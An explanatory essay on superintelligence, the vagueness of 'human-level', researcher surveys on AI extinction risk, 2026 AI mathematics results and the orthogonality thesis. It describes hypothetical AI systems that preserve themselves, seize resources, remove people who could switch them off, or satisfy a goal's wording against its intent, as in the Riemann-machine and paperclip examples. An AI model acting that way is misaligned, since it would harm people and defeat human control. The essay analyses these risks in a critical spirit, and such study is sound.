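# Superintelligence that ignores humans, and whether human-level intelligence is well defined

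## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI): a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some of the people who build AI, and many who write about its dangers, think that such a system could solve problems far out of human reach and still care nothing about human beings. Laid out in steps, the claim runs:

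1. AI reaches human-level intelligence, the level at which a machine matches people.
2. AI keeps improving until it far exceeds that level and becomes a superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence pursues goals in which people do not count.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. For instance, a person might expect machines to overtake us and also expect them to be kind.

Critics object that "human-level" is poorly defined, because nobody has settled which people the machine has to match, at which tasks or under what conditions. If they are right, the claim starts from an undefined level, and a forecast about reaching or passing that level is hard to check.

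### Superintelligence, human level and AGI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The passage appears in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a primer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make. He added the condition that the machine remain sufficiently controllable, which the primer's quotation omits and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*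 (2026) restores.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. MIRI admits that "much" and "practically" are vague. Bostrom kept the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, paraphrases it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. A current petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants development halted, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT professor Max Tegmark gives a more extreme example, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight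 billion people together.

These definitions measure the machine against different human benchmarks, from the cleverest individual to the whole species. The difference probably matters little for extremely capable machines, because a machine far better than all humans, individually or combined, at nearly everything would meet every definition.

"Human-level" has no such margin to spare, and neither does the term that often stands in for it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to do a broad range of cognitive tasks, and many writers, though not all, add that it must do them as well as people do. Three recent surveys of researchers show how far the details vary:

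- The news outlet Cybernews, whose poll Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.
- Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used the term for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.
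- The research group AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

A system could meet the Cybernews definition and fall well short of the other two. Even a single definition does not produce agreement. Of the 103 researchers who answered Cybernews in early October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can ever build it. (That is about 23 people and 4 people, so the percentages are rough.)

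### Goals and indifference

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Brundage's review gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. Staying alive and preventing the grass from being mowed would be instrumental goals. The example illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom also claims that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which he calls instrumental convergence.

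Indifference, in this debate, means having goals that give human welfare no weight of its own, for good or ill. A malicious system, by contrast, would have human harm among its final goals. MIRI's primer allows that a badly programmed machine could be malevolent but describes another case as more likely, in which the machine's goals looked safe to its designers but turn out to be easiest to achieve by diverting resources from sustaining human life. The primer quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that people are made of atoms the AI can use for other things.

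Indifference can end in three different ways. Suppose a firm is building a warehouse in a field where voles live, and has nothing against the voles. If they live beyond the fence, the firm leaves them alone, since going after them would cost money and gain nothing. If their burrows lie under the foundations, the diggers kill them without anyone thinking about it. If they gnaw through the cables, the firm calls an exterminator.

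In this comparison, the superintelligence is the firm and people are the voles. The system might leave people alone, harm them as a side effect of taking land, energy or materials, or remove them on purpose because they could switch it off or otherwise get in its way. Deliberate removal would look like malice to its victims, but an indifferent system could do it too. Unlike a malicious system, it would have no reason to pursue people who posed no threat and had nothing it needed. So indifference alone is not enough to predict extinction without further premises about what the system wants, how much of the world it would use to get it, and whether people can obstruct it.

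Neither word fits a disaster caused by an AI whose goal is about people but badly specified. Brundage repeats a warning from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. People discussing AI risk often fail to distinguish this case from indifference, and some of the survey questions below also combine the two.

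### How common the belief is

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers on these matters four times since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

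The headline question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, while 26% put it at 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round, in which between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

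The survey's 2023 round drew press criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and an obvious suspicion is that worried people are more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median as everyone else. The opposite bias is still possible, because researchers who find the whole topic silly may ignore the email, though AI Impacts doubts that there are enough of them to matter much. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the relevant venues. As AI Impacts itself stresses, all the answers are guesses about something without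 precedent.

Taken at face value, the figures support "common" as a description of taking the danger seriously, but not of expecting the catastrophe to happen. About half of the respondents give it at least a 10% chance. The median answer is 10%, and no more than 26% of respondents can have put it above 50%.

In the same survey, 46% of respondents called powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, while 83% said the same of the spread of false information and 77% of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. These results are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

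None of these survey results measure whether people believe a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans. The headline question is about an outcome, and respondents did not have to say what would cause it. "Badly set goals" is closer, but it covers the concrete coffins example as well as the warehouse one.

Severin Field's survey shows more of the reasoning. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics. The table covers five of his nine statements. It gives the share who agreed with each one, and each group's mean answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

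| Statement in Field's survey | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
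| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The column for safety researchers includes at most about ten people, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended, so it is weak evidence about the profession. The split across the whole sample is more informative. Half expect drives of the kind that instrumental convergence predicts, and more than a third expect no drives at all.

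However, most of them did not know the argument by name. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which his detailed results contradict.) People who knew the concept better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. This seems too strong given his data, because the correlation is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who think the risk is overblown have little reason to read about it. Field also had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no significant change in their views.

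### Serious risk without indifference

Someone can believe that AI poses serious risks without believing that it will be indifferent to people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough. The harms they rated most severe included weapons and cyberattacks, competition between developers, the centralisation of power and false information. Most of these require only people with bad aims or bad incentives. Respondents to the Cybernews poll also mostly thought the main dangers came from human use of AI and its effects on society.

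Perfect obedience could be dangerous too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told his followers in September 2026 that if the companies did manage to control superintelligence, they would have created the most intense concentration of power in history, in the hands of a few. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) sums up the researchers' fear as "loss of control", but that phrase does not specify how the escaped system would regard people.

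With those distinctions in place, the main camps are easier to tell apart:

- Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it with present methods, will kill everyone, and Yudkowsky declines to soften this into a percentage.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, treats extinction as a live possibility that nobody knows how to estimate, and in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* he calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".
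- Others worry mainly about what people will do with AI, through misuse, rivalry or concentrated power.
- Those whom Field groups under "AI as controllable tool" expect systems without drives of their own that people can switch off, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has put the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero.
- Some doubt the climb to superintelligence: the economist Robin Hanson sees no single place where a project could improve "intelligence" and so outrun the world, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in September 2026 that current systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.
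- Critics of the yardstick say that "human-level" is too ill-defined for the claim to be assessable at all.

People move between these camps. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought AI research might hit a wall of complexity that human intelligence may also face. Such a wall would rule out superintelligence as Bostrom describes it. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report and has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity".

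The essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* offers a reply to critics of the human-level yardstick. It imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking. This machine would not meet Good's definition, but it could still cure cancer or conquer the earth. On this view, the important question is whether a machine can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs, and "human-level" was only a convenient shorthand.

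## What a superintelligence is expected to solve, and what AI has solved so far

Most people who want to build a superintelligence, and most who fear one, believe it could solve problems that humans can't. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that AI would bring "massive prosperity" and eventually fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted an end to ageing, illness, pollution, hunger and poverty. Both predictions appear in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a sceptical 2025 paper from Stellenbosch University.

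An essay in Persuasion against banning superintelligence suggests that advanced AI could produce a universal vaccine and help against asteroids, runaway climate change and famine. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes that such AI could solve problems that might otherwise take humans centuries.

These lists combine problems that are hard for different reasons. Some need only thinking, some also need experiments and time, and some need people to agree. More intelligence helps a great deal with the thinking but much less with the rest.

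### What holds a problem up

Proving the Riemann hypothesis takes only thinking, without a laboratory or anyone's permission, so a faster or cleverer thinker has an advantage at every stage. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains his guess that all the inputs at which a certain function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The positions of these inputs determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from the formula that estimates it.

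A universal vaccine needs experiments as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers spend two years designing a candidate and eight years making it, testing it in animals and running trials in people. A system that designs the candidate in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to eight. It could save more time by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, or by planning better trials and running several at once. But to find out whether protection lasts five years, researchers must vaccinate people and wait five years, unless an early measurement, such as antibody levels, already predicts the answer. They can only establish that it does by following earlier patients. A superintelligence could learn more from existing data than we do, but it would still lack data that nobody has collected.

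Solving climate change requires countries to agree. In a simple example, 100 equal countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. A country that cuts loses 10 units and produces 50 units of benefit, which all 100 countries share equally, so each gets 0.5. If every country cuts, each loses 10 and receives 50, a net gain of 40. But whatever the others do, each country is 9.5 units better off if it doesn't cut. A superintelligence could explain this flawlessly to all 100 governments without removing the incentive to skip the cut.

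What it could do is change the numbers. If it invented a technology that brought the cost of a cut below 0.5, each country would cut for its own sake and they would need no treaty. Clean energy that is cheaper than coal would be an example. Failing that, it could draft a better treaty with penalties for cheating, but governments would still have to sign and enforce it. (A system might also get its way by manipulating or coercing the governments, which is not what most people have in mind when they hope AI will fix the climate.)

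Most of the promised advances face more than one of these obstacles. Cheap fusion power, for example, would probably take new ideas, test reactors and planning permission. Once AI has sped up the ideas, progress would be limited by how long the reactors and permits take.

### How often AI solves open problems in mathematics

AI's most impressive results so far are in mathematics, where progress is limited mainly by thinking and checking has become easy. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. A small piece of code called the kernel accepts or rejects the logic. The kernel can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

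Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem mathematicians care about. A person has to confirm that and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made both points about ten results from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time. An earlier claim gave reason for caution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, replied that the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about.

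Bloom later helped set up a more careful test, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). He picked 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, that he considered significant and difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt and no internet access. The models had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

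Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to 5 of 68 and cost more than $220,000 in computing. Each successful run on the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 limit explains part of the low score. But larger budgets weren't always enough, since another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. The requirement to write everything in Lean may also have lowered the score. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem earlier, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

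These figures went out of date within weeks. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many by OpenAI's release. That is a quarter of a deliberately hard list in about two months. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it isn't a success rate comparable to the 2 in 68. A collection of successes also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

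Working mathematicians have taken up AI quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using it rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. AI has now contributed to claimed solutions of two of them, and independent checks have gone much further for one than for the other.

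On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 AI agents work for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, then set roughly 10,000 to work on Navier–Stokes. These agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean.

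The proof describes a vortex that tightens and speeds up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's wording of the problem permits such a force, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two of the statements in the official problem. A breakdown with no outside force would be a stronger result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved one in a 79-page paper on 20 November. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and according to the Hindustan Times, nobody outside the team had checked it.

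OpenAI's September proof is better supported, but outsiders have not yet settled its status. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but still wrote "if the result holds up". TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that Clay requires publication in an approved outlet, followed by at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance. Clay therefore can't rule on the proof before autumn 2028, and OpenAI says it won't seek the prize anyway. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* still counted the Poincaré conjecture, which a human proved, as the only Millennium problem solved.

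Credit for the proof is also disputed. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours about work by Alpöge and Buckmaster. When it finished, it proposed a joint announcement, learned that they had been working on a version of the Euler equations, and acknowledged their priority on that problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI pursued the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies all the allegations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished work.

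The rumour that other people may have just solved a related problem also matters for judging what the machines did alone. It was a useful hint about where to direct 10,000 agents, and by OpenAI's own account, people supplied it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had far more outside checking. On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis and had only made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day or so, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the formal statement of the problem, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic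 researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT said he had verified the proof on his own computer.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a third set of checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written kernel found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it.

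Alpöge guided much of the work, choosing the approach and pushing towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He says he doesn't yet fully understand the result. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof, but said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, which he wrote with the help of several AI models, still reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians expected a proof to provide ideas they could use elsewhere, and extracting those may take years.

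### Outside mathematics

The evidence from other sciences is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI company announces that its model has helped discover a new enzyme, and a laboratory replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model. If the laboratory is right, the model's contribution could still be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that AI can do biology without slow laboratory research.

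Medicine and materials science also have nothing comparable to Lean, as the Hindustan Times article notes. A model can generate thousands of flawed proofs without causing much trouble because Lean's kernel rejects them, but somebody would have to test each flawed drug candidate. Progress in these fields will therefore probably be slower than in mathematics, even if the models turn out to be just as good at generating ideas about biology.

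### The Stellenbosch paper's doubts

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* responds to people who would accept more warming now from the energy used to develop AI, in the hope that a superintelligence will later fix the climate. It concludes that we have too little reason to expect a superintelligence that can solve major human problems, so we shouldn't take substantial risks to get one.

The argument starts from the idea that intelligence has many dimensions. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, suited to their different lives, and a creature can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. A machine with the greatest possible ability on every dimension might solve any problem that has a solution. But nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take so long that the answer comes too late to help with climate change. A more limited machine is more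 plausible, but its designers would have to restrict its abilities without knowing which ones the solution requires, so they might leave out some that it needs.

According to the paper, poverty and pollution persist partly because many actors habitually follow their own short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, be affordable and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution.

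The choice between a maximal machine and a limited one seems less awkward than the paper suggests. A useful system doesn't have to be the best possible at everything, and developers don't have to decide in advance which abilities to leave out, since they can build general systems and see what those systems do. According to the paper, there is also no good reason to assume that fluency with language can develop into scientific creativity. In 2026, Claude, a language model, supplied key steps in a proof that people had sought for 167 years, which counts against that doubt, at least in mathematics.

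An optimist could go further and argue that every solved problem weakens the paper's case. This is a good argument for problems that need only thinking. It has some force for problems that need experiments, since better ideas mean fewer wasted trials, but an 88-hour proof is no evidence of how long a trial takes. It has very little force for problems that need agreement. The main exception is an invention so cheap that people would adopt it out of self-interest, without a treaty, as in the emissions example. According to the paper, a superintelligence might find such an invention for the climate, but there is a significant chance that it won't. The mathematics results are little help in predicting which will happen.

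The advice against gambling with the climate holds up better than some of the paper's premises, because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at science. The paper warns that the attempt to build superintelligence could itself cause human extinction through climate change, but it doesn't estimate how much warming the extra data centres would cause, so it is hard to say how large the gamble is.

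### Whose problem the system is working on

A person or a company chose the problem in each of the main 2026 results. Epoch AI gave its models a formal statement and used a proof checker that accepts only a proof or disproof of that exact statement, even if a submission is designed to cheat. Mathematics is unusual in allowing this. Nobody can write "end hunger" or "cure ageing" in a form that a proof checker can verify, so a system working on those goals would have far more room to satisfy the wording without doing what people intended.

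A capable system doesn't help with a problem if it is working on something else. Brundage's grass-counting agent might be able to design a vaccine but would never do so. Even when people choose the problem, the result may be bad, as in the old thought experiment about a machine that uses up the planet to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

This is where the Persuasion essay goes too fast. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual warnings and noticing how much more plausible they become. But the same ability would serve either purpose, so the swap can't show which one to expect. The essay's real support is its separate claim that AI systems won't develop goals of their own. If so, people will be able to point them at vaccines and clean energy, and the benefits will follow as fast as trials and politics allow. (People could also point them at weapons, as the essay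 acknowledges.)

Rafizadeh hopes instead that intelligence far beyond ours might be kind without anyone making it so, though he grants that nobody has observed intelligence at that scale. The Stellenbosch paper, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, argues that a machine able to find what people have missed would need the freedom to set its own goals, and that some of those goals could be bad for us.

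## Why skill at solving problems does not imply concern for people

Rafizadeh's hope depends on some link between intelligence and kindness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that there doesn't have to be one. Under his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He treats intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. A highly intelligent agent could want to cure diseases, or it could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible "in principle", and much of the later confusion comes from people overlooking that qualification.

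Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or how well an agent finds ways to achieve its goals, whatever they are. It leaves out decency and good judgement about what is worth wanting, which people sometimes have in mind when they call someone intelligent. Some critics charge that the argument later reverts to this broader meaning. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *Arguing Orthogonality Published Form*, thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and suggests "efficiency" instead.

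The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Neither exception implies that an intelligent machine must be kind.

### One planner with two goals

A computer that runs a reservoir above a village might list possible plans, predict the outcome of each, score the outcomes, and carry out the plan with the highest score. Its skill is how many good plans it finds and how accurately it predicts their outcomes, while its goal is the rule it uses to score them.

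Here are four plans, with invented numbers. Rule A scores a plan only by how much electricity it generates. Rule B starts from the same score and subtracts one point for every home the plan floods.

| Plan | Electricity | Homes flooded | Score under rule A | Score under rule B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the water at its present level | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Raise the water | 130 | 40 | 130 | 90 |
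| Raise the water and wall off the village | 124 | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Dam the next valley as well | 200 | 300 | 200 | −100 |

A mediocre planner might not think of damming the next valley. The computer raises the water and floods 40 homes under rule A, but builds the wall under rule B. Nothing else about it has changed. In both cases it predicts equally well that raising the water would flood the homes, but under rule A that prediction has no effect on the score.

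A better planner also considers damming the next valley. Under rule A it floods 300 homes instead of 40, while under rule B it still builds the wall. The extra skill makes rule A more dangerous but doesn't turn it into rule B. The villagers affect the choice only if someone includes them in the rule and gives them enough weight. If the rule subtracted only a tenth of a point for each flooded home, damming the next valley would still score highest, at 170.

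In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an extreme version of this kind of design called AIXI, an idealised agent that exists only as mathematics. AIXI considers every program that could be generating what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. The reward comes from outside the agent, so the same formula works for any reward. AIXI illustrates the thesis well, but it doesn't prove that anyone can build such an agent, because no computer can run it exactly.

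Nobody can find a scoring rule to edit inside a trained neural network, and the network may not have a single goal. How closely such networks resemble the reservoir computer is an open question.

### The machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis

In one old example, someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an extraordinary mathematical problem, and it turns the planet into computers to help find a proof, with no regard for people. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, though *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, calls him only a possible source. In that entry's version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

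The machine needs no grudge against us to get there. Suppose that its existing computers give it a 60% chance of finding a proof, and that converting the planet would raise this to 90%. If its score is simply the chance of a proof, converting the planet wins by 30 points, and the deaths of eight billion people take nothing off. (More computing power would help with many other goals too, which is an instance of instrumental convergence.)

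Finding a proof might not stop the Riemann machine. Bostrom makes this point about a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep testing whether there were 32 and whether they met the specification. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would carry on as long as no other action scored higher. Similarly, the Riemann machine might assign its proof a 99% chance of being correct and use another planet's worth of computers to reach 99.9%. A penalty for using resources could stop this, but again someone would have to include it in the score.

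Anyone who asked for the proof would be horrified by the result, but they probably wouldn't think to rule it out beforehand. Minsky (1984) discussed the general problem in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He expected people to stop describing processes to computers and start describing the results they wanted. He warned that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding exactly how a machine will fulfil our wishes.

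Kontorovich (2023), in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, was more hopeful about the same project. The paper listed an AI solution of the Riemann hypothesis as a possible "Holy Grail", and considered that the proof might be a million lines long and incomprehensible. Alpöge and Claude's proof ran to about 17 million lines at first, but it didn't need a planet's worth of computers. This is little evidence of what a machine like Minsky's would do with a problem that did need them, because Claude was working with a mathematician who chose the approach, and nobody had given it one overriding goal and the power to seize whatever would help.

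The same reasoning applies to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine with the sillier goal of turning as much matter as possible into paperclips. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about it in 2003, though Bostrom has said he doesn't expect this particular scenario to happen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that "psychopath" would be the wrong word for such a machine, because it would pursue its goal in a way too unfamiliar for any type of human to be a useful comparison. A psychopath still wants recognisably human things, such as money or status.

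The Riemann machine is a more uncomfortable example than the paperclip maximizer, which nobody would consider wise. A machine that produced deep mathematics might seem wise for a long time, and we might trust it more than we should.

### Possible, likely, and what training produces

People often run together three claims about an indifferent superintelligence:

- Such a mind is possible.
- Such a mind is likely.
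- Present training methods produce such minds.

Bostrom's thesis is only about logical possibility, as he specifies in a footnote. He adds there that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, notes that he is similarly cautious when he discusses final goals that are stable and outweigh everything else. He supposes that programmers could give an AI such goals, but doesn't predict that they will.

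The name of the orthogonality thesis can mislead. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, so readers can easily take the thesis to mean that you can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. If they also believe that only a tiny fraction of conceivable goals leave room for people, disaster starts to look almost certain.

But that conclusion assumes that goals are chosen roughly at random. Suppose one conceivable goal in a million is safe for us. Developers who picked a goal at random would have one chance in a million of getting a safe superintelligence, while developers who aimed for a safe goal might succeed half the time. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases. Someone who expects disaster can fairly demand that developers explain why they would hit such a small target. Meeting that demand takes evidence about developers and their methods, which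 a thesis about possible minds doesn't provide.

Armstrong goes a little further than Bostrom. He argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Someone who denies this has to believe some odd things, for instance that an agent with a certain goal could build a superintelligence but never one that shared its goal. However, Armstrong is arguing against the claim that every superintelligence people design must end up with one of a small set of goals. Someone who thinks that most of them would probably turn out friendly can accept nearly everything he says.

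The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar complaint in 2016, after Yudkowsky asked him which step of the argument he rejected. Yudkowsky had included "AIs are not automatically nice" in his summary of the thesis. Caplan agreed, but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since humanity isn't automatically nice either. He thought the argument instead needed the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose.

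One of Caplan's readers replied that every large program ever written has had bugs, so people could make a dangerous AI without wanting to. This seems right, but most bugs just make a program work badly. The risk depends on how often an error would leave the system highly capable but give it a bad goal.

Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This was a reasonable guess in 2012, because people mostly imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. It is less obvious today, because developers start with models trained on huge amounts of human writing. Getting one of these models to do nothing but calculate pi might be harder than getting it to behave like a fairly considerate person, though behaving considerately is not the same as caring about people.

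His paper also suggests two ways a real machine's goals could end up close to what we want. Competent designers might give it the goal they intended. Or a machine made by copying a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, although errors in the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them.

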